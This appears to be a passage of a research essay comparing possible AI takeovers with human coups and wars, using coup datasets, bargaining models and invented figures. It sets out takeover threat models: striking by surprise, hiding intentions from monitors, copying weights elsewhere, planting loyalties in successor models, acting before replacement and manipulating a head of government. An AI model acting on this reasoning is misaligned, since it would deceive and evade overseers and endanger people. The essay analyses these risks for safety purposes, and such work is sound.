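Powell and Thyne's list gives a single date for each coup attempt, so we can't calculate an average length to compare with the 321-day average for wars that no other state joins. The cases described earlier suggest that a coup's outcome is usually clear within hours or days. The consequences can last much longer. Powell and Thyne say the 1975 coup in Bangladesh sparked 25 years of violence.

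De Bruin found that just under half of coup attempts involve fatalities. Coups against military regimes were less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships. She argues that military rulers can better estimate whether a coup will succeed and care more about the harm done by suppressing it by force. They also tend to fare better after losing power than other dictators, so they have less reason to use extreme measures to keep it. Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Coups were no more violent against rulers who used counterbalancing (a second armed force outside the regular chain of command) than against other rulers.

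The share of coup attempts with any deaths does not distinguish the shooting of one guard from a massacre. It also leaves out violence by a junta after it takes power. Even so, wars are far deadlier. Lindley and Schildkraut's figures add up to about 31 million battle deaths, or about 6.5 million without the two world wars. That is an average of about 85,000 for each of the other 77 wars, although a few very large wars pull the average up.

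Wars probably give more warning than coups, though there are no comparable figures for warning time. States often threaten each other or move troops before a war, and one of the datasets that Lindley and Schildkraut use records such threats and displays of force. Coup plotters usually try hard to hide an attempt until it begins. The difference is one of degree, because wars can also begin with a surprise attack, and a government facing a coup may know that conditions are dangerous without knowing who will act or when.

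### Which attempts reach the record

Plotters choose when to act, and this makes the success rate of coups easy to misread. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, describe the choice with a simple formula. If *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the payoff from winning and *C* is the (negative) payoff from failing, the expected payoff from a coup is

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

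Plotters act if this is better than *S*, the value of leaving things as they are, which means that

*p* > (*S* − *C*) / (*B* − *C*).

With the invented values *S* = 0, *B* = 1 and *C* = −3, plotters need a chance of success above 75 per cent. If failure would be only as bad for them as success would be good, so that *C* = −1, they need just over 50 per cent. Plotters can also misjudge *p*, and some act because they fear the ruler is about to arrest them, which makes *S* very low. We therefore can't infer the odds plotters think they need from the observed success rate of about half.

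The success rate among actual attempts is even less informative about people who never acted. It can be 50 per cent even when most people who would like to attempt a coup have very poor odds. Suppose that 1,000 groups of officers would like to overthrow their governments, and that 900 of them have a 5 per cent chance of success while the other 100 have a 50 per cent chance. If only the better-placed groups act, researchers will record 100 attempts and about 50 successes. If every group had acted, about 95 would have succeeded, a rate of 9.5 per cent.

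Including conspiracies, as the 41 per cent figure does, corrects for only part of this. Governments may have invented some of the recorded conspiracies. If half of the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies never existed, the rate rises from 41 to 46 per cent. Some real plots also leave no trace, because the plotters lost their nerve or never found enough support. Nobody knows how many of these there were, but if there were 281 in addition to all the recorded ones, the rate falls to 33 per cent. The classification of an event as a plot or an attempt can also change. The Cline Center has reclassified an event in Brazil in December 2022 from an attempted coup to a conspiracy.

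Selection affects the record of wars too. A government that expects to lose may give in before fighting starts, which removes some of the initiators' easiest victories from the list of wars. A president's resignation under pressure from his generals may also never appear in a list of coups. Both success rates therefore describe cases where the target did not give in first.

The cases are also not independent. Gassebner and colleagues note that 14 per cent of coups happen in a year when the same country has already had one. Two attempts by rival factions in the same army provide less information than two attempts in unrelated countries, so the effective number of cases is smaller than the total. The dependence seems to be stronger within countries than between them, since an earlier study they cite found that coups do not spread from one country to another.

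### What makes an attempt more likely

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups, and a cause can look important in one statistical model but not in another. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 of them with a method called extreme bounds analysis, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran more than three million models. Each included income, economic growth, democracy and the country's history of coups, along with the cause they were testing and up to three other proposed causes. They called a cause robust if at least 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

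Most of the proposed causes failed the test, including income, democracy and characteristics of the military, such as measures meant to prevent coups. Slow economic growth, a previous coup and signs of political instability such as government crises, purges and strikes were associated with a higher risk of a coup. So was repression, which fits poorly with the simple idea that fear of punishment deters plotters. Secure property rights and democratic neighbours were associated with a lower risk, as was fast population growth, which the researchers had not expected.

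When Gassebner and colleagues compared each country only with itself at other times, the indicator of whether it had ever had a coup no longer passed their test. This indicator changes at most once in a country's history, so it provides little variation to compare. The time since the last coup still mattered. A recent coup might make another easier by showing officers that it can be done, but the conditions that caused the first one might also still be there.

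The analysis shows correlations and cannot prove that any of these factors causes coups. The researchers also stress that a factor that fails such a demanding test may still be relevant. The results give a general warning that some periods are more dangerous than others, but they concern attempts by people against governments. Many of the variables have no obvious equivalent for AI systems. For example, there is no reason to assume that an AI system would be more likely to attempt a takeover during a recession.

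### The record of rich democracies

Coups in rich, long-established democracies are very rare. Only 12 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded took place in Europe, and four of those succeeded. The record partly supports some people's view that a coup in such a country, with or without AI, is hardly worth worrying about, but that support is weaker than it looks.

Lists of military coups can miss seizures of power by people who already hold office. Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan all weakened the checks on their power over several years without needing soldiers to take the capital. South Korea, a rich democracy, came close to a more abrupt seizure of this kind. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law, and he lifted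 it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude this case because it was a self-coup, but the Cline Center's list could include it.

According to Illinois Newsroom's *Cline Center Designates Capitol Violence As 'Attempted Coup'*, the Cline Center compared the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 with the five elements of its definition and classified it as an attempted coup. The attack would be hard to fit into Powell and Thyne's definition, since the attackers were trying to keep the sitting president in power. Whether the United States has had a recent coup attempt thus depends on the definition used.

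Another problem is survivorship bias. Argentina was among the richest countries in the world before its long series of coups, and Chile looked like a stable democracy until its coup in 1973. If we decide after a coup that a country was never really stable or democratic, and so remove it from the class, the class will always have a good record. France is also hard to classify. In 1958 an army revolt in Algeria helped bring Charles de Gaulle to power through a largely legal process, and in 1961 generals in Algiers tried and failed to reverse his policy there by force.

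Rich democracies have also had much in common since 1945, including alliances, military technology and political ideas. Their years without a coup are therefore not independent, which makes them weaker evidence. Suppose that 30 such countries had gone 50 years without a coup, for a total of 1,500 country-years. A standard rule of thumb says that after *n* independent trials with no event, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 0.2 per cent a year. But if the shared conditions mean that the 1,500 country-years provide only as much evidence as 150 independent ones, the upper limit is 2 per cent a year. Over five years, one country's chance of a coup could then be as high as about 1 per cent under the first limit and 10 per cent under the second. Both limits apply only if the conditions of those 50 years continue, and rapid advances in AI could change them.

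The upper limit is the highest rate of coups in rich democracies that is consistent with the record, and the true rate may be much lower. The attempts in France in 1961 and South Korea in 2024 both failed, which is some evidence that institutions there could resist. But it is hard to tell which feature of these countries protects them, because rich democracies also tend to have few past coups and secure property rights. Gassebner and colleagues found that neither income nor democracy reliably predicted fewer attempts once their models allowed for other factors.

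### What the records can say about AI

The chance that an AI system takes power by something like a coup can be split into two parts:

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

The records of coups help estimate how likely a takeover attempt is to succeed. Among humans, attempts by insiders succeed about half the time, by the low standard of holding power for a week. The records do not show how likely an AI system is to make an attempt, because human attempts depend on how many officers have grievances, ambitions and troops. If an AI system's attempt had the same 50 per cent chance of success, a 0.1 per cent chance of an attempt would give a 0.05 per cent chance of takeover, and a 20 per cent chance of an attempt would give 10 per cent. People who disagree about which estimate is right disagree about how AI systems would behave, and the history of coups cannot settle that.

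The 50 per cent success rate may not apply to AI systems either. It comes from human plotters who knew their colleagues, usually had a lot to lose and chose when to act. An AI system that waited for much better odds would succeed more often when it did act. One that misunderstood how people would respond, or acted early because it expected its developers to replace it, might fail more often. Similarly, states that started wars since 1945 have won a third of them, but that rate covers only states that had already decided to fight, so it cannot show how often an AI system would decide to.

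## Would an AI find a coup worth attempting when a war is not?

To judge whether an AI system would attempt a takeover, we have to compare what it could gain by seizing power with what it could get lawfully. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI systems, argues that the lawful option would usually be better. His argument depends on the losses a war would cause, so it matters whether a coup would cause the same losses.

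### The case for staying within the law

For the sake of argument, Barnett assumes that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours, and that a weak system will have reason to lie about them. But he doubts that a system would suddenly strike once it grew strong enough. Instead of trying to take over the world and everyone's property, it could trade, compromise and grow rich under the law, and spend its wealth on whatever it wants. Even if it could win a fight, it might have no good reason to start one, because trading could leave it better off.

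He argues that fighting tends to be the worse choice because war uses up resources that could have produced something, and because whoever starts a war may lose it, which is a very bad outcome for anyone who dislikes risk. He adds that if people are easy to defeat, they also pose little threat to the AI system's power, so it gains less by defeating them.

Barnett expects AI systems to inherit much of today's law, so people might keep a lot of wealth even after AI systems had become far more powerful than them. He says war can still happen when someone is irrational, unwilling to compromise or mistaken about the odds, and he puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent. He also calls revolutions a reasonable reference class for AI takeover. But when he weighs the losses from war, he treats subverting the legal system as basically the same thing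 as going to war with the other people and AI systems that live under it. Coup plotters also subvert the legal system, but they try to do it without starting that war.

In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett objects that the usual argument for expecting a violent takeover "proves too much". Hardly any two people share all their values, so if different values were enough to make powerful agents seize power, history would contain far more attempts. This is a good objection to the claim that different values are sufficient for violence, but a weaker one to the claim that they are dangerous in someone who also has an easy opportunity to seize power, since most people never get one. Senior military officers sometimes do, and the world has had several coup attempts a year since 1950.

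### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

The political scientist James Fearon set out the model behind Barnett's claim in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In it, A and B are dividing something worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and A wins with probability *p*. Whoever wins, fighting leaves A worse off by *a* and B worse off by *b*. On average, fighting gives A *p* − *a* and B 1 − *p* − *b*.

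A therefore prefers any share *x* that is larger than *p* − *a*. B would keep 1 − *x*, and prefers that to fighting if 1 − *x* is larger than 1 − *p* − *b*, which means that *x* is smaller than *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer a peaceful split whenever

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

This is the bargaining range, and its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of fighting. For example, if *p* = 0.7 and each side's cost is 0.1, A would accept anything above 0.6 and B anything below 0.8. A's superior strength gets it a larger share but doesn't give it a reason to fight.

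Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. A common reply to Barnett is that the waste of a war on Earth would be negligible to an AI system that hoped to use the resources of space. If so, *a* is close to zero, and the bargaining range in the example would run from just under 0.7 to 0.8, because the humans would still want to avoid their own costs. A huge prize would make the AI system a harder bargainer, but there would still be deals that both sides preferred to war.

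Those deals might not be very good for people. The AI system would never accept less than *p* − *a*, so people could keep at most 1 − *p* + *a*. If *p* were 0.99 and *a* were 0.02, they could keep at most 3 per cent of what was at stake. The less an AI system would lose by fighting, the less people could demand for peace. One critic of Barnett argues that a settlement of this kind might not support the present population at its current standard of living. A deal could therefore prevent a war and still be a disaster for people.

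The model also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. An AI system that preferred an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half might fight even if a fair deal were available. Fearon thinks few leaders have had such preferences, because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, though Hitler is a possible exception. That reason may not apply to an AI system, whose attitude to risk would depend on how its developers trained it.

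### How rational sides can still end up fighting

Fearon identifies two main reasons why rational sides can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting. They may have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that both problems would be unusually severe between people and AI systems. An online exchange between Barnett and the writer Wei Dai partly inspired the paper, according to the forum post that introduced it.

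Goldstein's argument is about AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks the model would be of little use for understanding vastly stronger systems, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting, like a person stepping on an anthill.

Fearon illustrates the information problem with two people dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both know they have an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each feels certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

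Goldstein gives several reasons why people and AI systems might disagree in this way. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict. Nobody has fought such a conflict before, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some people may assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent and see nothing to negotiate about.

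Better diplomacy might not fix this. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal theory, explains that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have private information about their military strength. A strong side will accept only a large share, but if claiming to be strong were enough to get one, a weak side would make the same claim. The claim therefore has to carry some risk of war, or nobody would believe it. This is true even if both sides could sign a binding treaty and neither would gain by striking first.

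The problem of trust arises because the balance of power can change. Goldstein expects AI systems to become more capable, perhaps in sudden jumps. People might then refuse a deal because they expect the AI systems to demand better terms later. The side that is losing power also has a reason to attack while it still can. His example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Some deals would themselves shift the balance. An AI system that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in the next dispute, and people who allowed an AI system to improve itself would face a stronger opponent.

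Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which rational sides can often avoid war when power shifts gradually, because they can adjust their terms as it shifts. The case for expecting war is therefore stronger if AI progress is abrupt than if it is fast but steady.

Goldstein also worries that the two sides would lack shared limits on how they fought. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities of their own to protect. This worry is more about how destructive a war would become than whether one would start, so it is less relevant to a coup, unless the coup fails and the fighting continues.

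Goldstein's paper covers war in the broad sense of large-scale, violent and sustained conflict, including civil war. One commenter on his forum post objected that neither humanity nor AI systems would be a unified party. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI system, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. Coup plotters can start with much less, because they plan to use the state's own power.

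### What secrecy changes

Fearon compares states that could gain by attacking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other "by stealth", but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't deter either from doing so, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

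In a well-ordered state, the government enforces deals through courts and police, which is part of why Barnett can expect AI systems to trade under the law. A successful coup gives the plotters control of the institutions that would have punished them, so the law deters them only to the extent that they expect to fail.

Secrecy also affects the bargaining. Suppose an AI system would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked by surprise, but a defender with advance warning could cut this to 0.3. Suppose also that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. These numbers and those in the rest of this section are invented.

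| | Surprise attack | Open negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's chance of winning a fight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| What fighting is worth to the AI system | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The most the defender would give up to avoid a fight | 0.8, if it knew | 0.4 |

An open threat from the AI system would warn the defender, which would then offer at most 0.4. A surprise attack is worth 0.6 to the AI system, so it does better by striking without warning. An unprepared defender would give up as much as 0.8 to avoid the attack if it understood the danger, but a defender that understood the danger would prepare, and would then have no reason to offer that much.

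More generally, surprise eliminates the bargaining range if it increases the attacker's chance of winning by more than the total cost of fighting. In the example, it adds 0.4 and the total cost is 0.2. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a page on a teaching website, explains this condition for states and says that the first-strike advantage is rarely large enough. That reassurance applies less to coups, which depend more on surprise and usually cost less. If a coup would cost the AI system 0.02 and the defender 0.05, an advantage of just over seven percentage points would be enough. Baliga and Sjöström likewise note that war may be unavoidable if one side can launch a surprise attack before the two sign a treaty.

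Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, and most historians of the case think its government would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI system with a hidden plan would have the same problem, and the people it was trying to convince might also be able to switch it off.

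The AI system could ask for better terms without revealing a plan. Barnett suggests, for example, that AI systems could campaign for their own rights. This would preserve surprise, but it might not get them much. Fearon shows that if making a claim has no downside and everyone has an incentive to exaggerate, listeners learn nothing from it. People who thought the AI system was harmless might therefore refuse terms they would have accepted if they had known what it could do.

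However, constant monitoring could reduce the advantage of surprise and make negotiation more attractive. If it reduced the chance of a successful surprise attack from 0.7 to 0.4, attacking would be worth 0.3 to the AI system. The defender would still offer up to 0.4 in open talks, so a deal would again be possible.

### Acting before a replacement arrives

One reply in Barnett's discussion is that an AI system might not have time to bargain. People may get better at building systems that share their goals, and may replace the current system with one whose goals it dislikes. A system with an advantage over people might therefore expect to lose that advantage soon and decide to use it. According to the same reply, it is hard to arrange a deal that transfers a lot of power in a short time, and long negotiations make it hard to take people by surprise.

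In Goldstein's account, AI systems are the rising side and people have a reason to strike early. But a particular AI system can be on the declining side, since a newer model may displace it even as AI as a whole grows more powerful. Both people and the current AI system could then have reasons not to wait. Robert Powell (2006), who is not the Powell who compiled the coup dataset, argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie both attacks to exploit surprise and attacks to prevent decline.

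A two-year example shows why generosity may not solve this problem. Suppose the resources at stake produce 1 each year, and an AI system could try to seize them now with a 0.7 probability of success but would lose 0.1 by trying. If it succeeds, it keeps them for both years, so the attempt is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1, or 1.3. If it doesn't act, its developers will replace it after the first year. Even if people give it everything this year, it gets only 1, which is less than the attempt is worth. They can also promise it something for next year, but by then it will have no way to enforce the promise.

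People could change this result if they could make a promise that would still bind them after the AI system is replaced. The result also depends on the system caring about what happens after it is gone. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explains that takeover is useful only to a system whose concerns extend far enough ahead for it to seize power and then use it. A system that only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes has no reason to mind being replaced next year.

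Barnett first responded that this scenario assumes a unified group of AI systems with goals unlike ours, which he doesn't expect to exist. But he agreed that the timing problem is real, and said he found it much stronger than the other arguments for a sudden and violent takeover. He thinks institutions should be flexible enough to adapt, because those who cannot get a fair deal from them may see a coup as their only option. He also suspects that existing institutions already are. That is harder to believe if the transfer of power has to happen within a few years, since constitutions and property laws usually change slowly.

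### How good would the odds have to be?

The condition under which human plotters attempt a coup can be adapted to an AI system. Let *s* be the share of everything at stake that it expects to get lawfully. A successful takeover brings it everything minus a cost *c*, and a failed one brings a loss of *L*. With a chance of success *p*, an attempt is better than the lawful share when

*p* > (*s* + *L*) / (1 − *c* + *L*).

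In the table below, the winner loses 0.3 in a war and 0.02 in a coup, since most of the armed forces never fight in a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

| Lawful share *s* | Loss on failure *L* | Chance needed for a war | Chance needed for a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
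| 0.3 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

In the first row, the lower cost of a coup means that an AI system with an even chance of success would attempt a coup but not a war. However, the penalty for failure matters more in this example. When *L* rises from 0.2 to 1, the chance of success needed for a coup rises from 0.42 to 0.66, which is higher than the chance needed for a war with the smaller penalty. The lawful share has a similarly large effect. An AI system that expected a lawful share of only 0.05 would attempt a coup with about a one-in-five chance of success, while one that expected 0.6 would need a chance better than two in three.

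These thresholds are only the odds of success an AI system would need. Its actual odds might be much better in a coup than in a war, or the reverse, and we can't determine which from the formula.

The prospect of replacement can make the threshold very low. If an AI system expects its developers to delete it whatever it does, it has no lawful share to protect, and a failed attempt leaves it no worse off. In the formula, *s* then equals −*L* and the threshold is zero, so any chance of success would be enough. A severe penalty for failed attempts therefore does little to deter a system that expects the same treatment for good behaviour.

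At the other extreme, suppose that the AI system is certain to win. The penalty for failure then no longer matters, and the system only compares its lawful share *s* with 1 − *c*. It would avoid a war if *s* were above 0.7, but it would avoid a coup only if *s* were above 0.98. Barnett's claim that an AI system might not want to take over even if it could do so easily is therefore much more plausible for a war than for a coup. A single system could still have much to gain even if, as Barnett could reply, AI systems as a group already owned nearly everything by then. If a thousand systems with different goals owned 99 per cent of the world between them, the share of any one of them could still be tiny.

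Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on the assumption that the AI system could win very easily. If its chances are well below 100 per cent, its choice depends on how bad failure would be for it and how good its best harmless alternative is. He also includes the system's attitude to the steps it would have to take. Coups usually require a long period of deception. If a trained aversion to deception lowered the value of trying by 0.2, whether or not the attempt succeeded, the threshold for a coup in the first row would rise from 0.42 to 0.59. This is slightly above the threshold for a war, although an aversion to killing would raise that threshold too. As Carlsmith notes, such inhibitions help only if developers can instil them, and a system with many routes to power might find one that its inhibitions don't cover.

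### Accomplices, exposure and a good lawful share

Barnett expects the future to contain many competing people, companies and AI systems, with no clear line between a human side and an AI side. If he is right, a single AI system would have to find allies before it could take over, and recruiting and rewarding them would take effort and resources.

Every approach to a potential ally risks exposing the plot. Suppose an AI system has a 70 per cent chance of success once its coup begins, but must first approach 20 potential allies, each of whom has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The plot stays secret with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, which reduces the overall chance of success to about 0.47. With a lawful share of 0.3 and a loss on failure of 0.2, the coup threshold is 0.42, so the attempt is still worthwhile. With 40 approaches, the overall chance would fall to about 0.31 and the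 attempt would no longer be worthwhile. How many approaches an AI system would need, and whether copies of the same model would report one another, depends on how well AI systems can coordinate.

Allies may also want a share of the gains. If the plotter had to promise them half of everything, *c* would be at least 0.5, and the threshold would rise from 0.42 to about 0.71. The leader could then lose more through a coup that took few resources to carry out than through a war it could win alone. *c* also includes any damage that follows the coup. An AI system that still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories could lose a great deal if they stopped working, even if it had seized power without violence.

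Barnett also thinks that AI systems will gradually get better at acting together, so people will notice the danger and be able to respond before it becomes extreme. One critic replied that people often notice a problem long before they deal with it, citing climate change. That is fair, but even a slow response could expose some plots. A human conspiracy can fail because one clerk reads a letter that reveals it, and an AI system might have to hide its intentions from other AI systems as well as people.

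Barnett's other response is to remove the motive by giving AI systems a good position under the law, for instance through legal rights. In the table, increasing the lawful share from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the threshold for a coup from 0.42 to 0.68. This works only if the AI system expects to keep its share. Another participant in Barnett's discussion imagined AI systems that acquired more than 95 per cent of the world's capital within a few years but had no say in political decisions. Governments might then tax or confiscate their wealth. An AI system that foresaw this would value the promised share much less.

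A larger lawful share can also make an AI system better able to seize the rest. Suppose an AI system with a lawful share of 0.3 has a 0.4 chance of carrying out a successful coup, just below its threshold of 0.42. If people double its share to 0.6, its threshold rises to 0.68, but the extra resources raise its chance of success to 0.7. The concession then leads to the attempt it was supposed to prevent. Baliga and Sjöström call this kind of problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. They also describe a way out, which is to make a series of small deals. These may be better than either a war or one large payment if power increases smoothly with wealth and the recipient can commit to peace for at least a short time.

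### Which parts of the war argument apply to coups

The wastefulness of war is the part of Barnett's argument that applies least to coups. Plotters choose a coup largely because they hope to take over a working state intact, and in the calculation above, the less they would lose by winning, the lower the odds of success they need. The claim that both sides would prefer to negotiate is also much weaker when the AI system's advantage depends on secrecy or is about to disappear. It applies better to AI systems whose strength is already obvious and which would lose little by stating their demands.

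The risk of losing gives an AI system as good a reason to avoid a coup as to avoid a war, provided that failure would leave it worse off than obedience. An appealing lawful alternative is also a reason to avoid either, though this depends on people being able to make promises that the AI system would believe. Both reasons can apply even if AI systems are not peaceful by nature, and people can influence both.

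All of this assumes that an AI system would judge its chances and interests fairly well. Barnett's argument depends on that assumption more than the opposing argument does. A system that overestimated its chances might attempt a coup against its own interests, and even a failed attempt could do serious damage.

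## Where would an AI seizure of power resemble a coup, and where would it differ?

An AI system's chance of success in a coup would depend on how far it shared a human plotter's advantages and weaknesses. Human plotters already work for the state, know which few positions matter, and can expect most other people to wait and see. But any new recruit might betray them, and if they win, they still need thousands of people to carry out their orders. AI systems might have some of these advantages without all of these weaknesses.

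### Working on the inside

A colonel planning a coup already has access to his barracks, and AI systems have a similar advantage inside the companies that build them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside those companies. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers there, so a company that automates their work can pull ahead of its rivals. The paper warns of a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. If assigned to AI research, such a system could build up access and resources through its ordinary duties. The company might even use it in place of the researchers who study AI safety.

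Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a measure of how much of its own research AI does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person oversees it. Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area.

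Anthropic produced this figure about itself. There is no standard method for measuring this, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The quarter of the work that Claude leads may also not be the most important quarter. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. The estimate of the speed-up is imprecise, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards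 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

AI systems are therefore well established inside at least one company, but a colonel also has soldiers who are used to obeying him. An AI agent (a copy of a model that carries out tasks on a computer) has a supervisor and a set of permissions, and usually no human subordinates. It may also be watched more closely than any officer. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitoring system screened every action before it took effect, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. How much this protects against a plot depends on whether the monitor would recognise the individual steps, each of which might look like routine engineering.

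In another respect the AI system is better placed than the colonel, because it might be able to influence what its successors want if it helps to train them. The colonel can't decide what the army's next recruits will want. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could start a chain in which a secret loyalty passes from one generation of systems to the next until it reaches the systems that an army uses. A system with unintended goals could try the same thing on its own behalf.

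None of these figures measures how far AI has entered ministries or armies. Forethought expects leaders to automate both, partly to get more loyal staff and partly because rival armies will be automating too. It also expects armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, though competition could push them to move faster. For now, AI has an inside position at AI companies and is only forecast to gain one in the institutions that command force.

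### What would there be to seize?

The Turkish plotters of 2016 targeted commanders, headquarters, the state broadcaster and transport links. Some of these control points have counterparts for an AI system. Unlike human plotters, an AI system would also depend on computing power (the chips and data centres it runs on) and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned in training).

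| Control point in a coup | Nearest counterpart for an AI system | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | The head of government | May be more useful in office than in custody |
| The broadcaster | Public and official communications | Publicity may do more harm than good |
| Barracks and headquarters | Command networks, including those that direct autonomous weapons | Orders can reach machines without passing through soldiers who might refuse |
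| None | Computing power | The system stops if people cut it off |
| None | Model weights | Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the system elsewhere |

Failure is less final for an AI system than for coup plotters, because its weights can be copied. Plotters lose a palace when loyal troops retake it, but if an AI system had secretly copied its weights to another site, its developers could shut down every copy they knew about without ending the attempt. However, the copies can't run without computing power, and large models need many expensive chips, housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. People can find those buildings and switch them off. Human plotters are less vulnerable in this respect because they don't need electricity to think.

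Command networks matter more as armies automate. The plotters in Moscow in 1991 formally controlled the army but came to doubt that their soldiers would shoot. A plotter who controlled autonomous weapons would have less reason for such doubts. Forethought describes a route in which someone with very strong hacking capabilities takes over military robots that the state has already deployed. As in earlier coups, the attacker might need only a fraction of the state's forces if they could stop the rest from intervening. However, breaking into several networks at once is harder than breaking into one. If an attacker needed five networks and had an independent 80 per cent chance with each (an invented figure), the chance of getting all five would be about 33 per cent.

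An AI system would also have less reason to announce what it had done. Human plotters go on air because they need other officers to believe the coup is succeeding. An AI system that controlled the right networks might prefer to let ministers and generals go on believing they were in charge. Powell and Thyne's definition requires a coup attempt to be overt, so a takeover that stayed hidden until nobody could reverse it would not count as a coup, even if the system had gained control of much the same positions that human plotters seize.

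### Working through the head of government

In a coup, a few people act and most do nothing. Some writers on AI risk think an AI system could gain power most easily by persuading or manipulating the head of government and leaving that person in office.

The argument starts from how states already work. Nearly every state has one identifiable leader whom the security forces obey, and the people below the leader have a strong interest in maintaining that obedience. In an emergency the leader gets wide discretion, and subordinates usually carry out orders of doubtful legality. Rapid progress in AI would itself be an emergency, requiring quick decisions with little certainty. In the United States, courts often defer to the president on national security and take months to rule when they don't, while Congress and elections are slower still. The president might do something irreversible before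 any of them could intervene.

An AI system seeking power could build its own base from nothing, but this would be slow and people would probably notice. Using an existing one would be quicker. The American occupiers of Japan after 1945 governed through the emperor and the existing bureaucracy, whereas dismantling the Iraqi state in 2003 led to chaos. With a president's help, an AI system might obtain computing power and have the government obstruct its rivals. Later it could push the president aside, or satisfy his more limited wishes and keep everything else. Until then, the president might look much like any leader gathering power in a crisis. The argument is stronger for China, where fewer institutions can check the leader.

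This kind of takeover resembles a coup in that it relies on bystanders going along. Officials don't have to support the plan or even know about it, and each order only has to be ambiguous enough that refusing seems riskier than complying. But nobody unseats the executive, so it would be at most a self-coup. Powell and Thyne's success rate of about half excludes self-coups, which these writers consider the easiest route.

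Matthews's figures on captured leaders don't transfer directly either. Loyal units could still rally around a president under an AI system's influence, and they would follow his orders, which might help the AI system more than arresting him would.

The argument is more convincing about the value of a president's authority than about how an AI system would gain it. A president has advisers, rivals, relatives and intelligence services, many of whom would want to know why he had changed his mind. Other AI systems might give him different advice. He also wants to keep his job and would have reason to distrust anything that might replace him, though a clever adviser could turn that fear against his rivals. Checks on a president sometimes work quickly, as in December 2024, when legislators in Seoul voted down martial law within hours.

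A coup would also give an AI system control of only one country. A system that controlled the American president would still face China, and one that controlled China's government would still face the United States. Forethought partly answers this by arguing that very rapid AI development might give one country such a large advantage that whoever took control of it could go on to control the rest of the world. Global control would require a much larger lead than a coup does, so that claim needs separate evidence.

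### Can copies keep a secret?

In the earlier example, an AI system approached 20 potential allies, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, and the plot had a 0.67 probability of staying secret.

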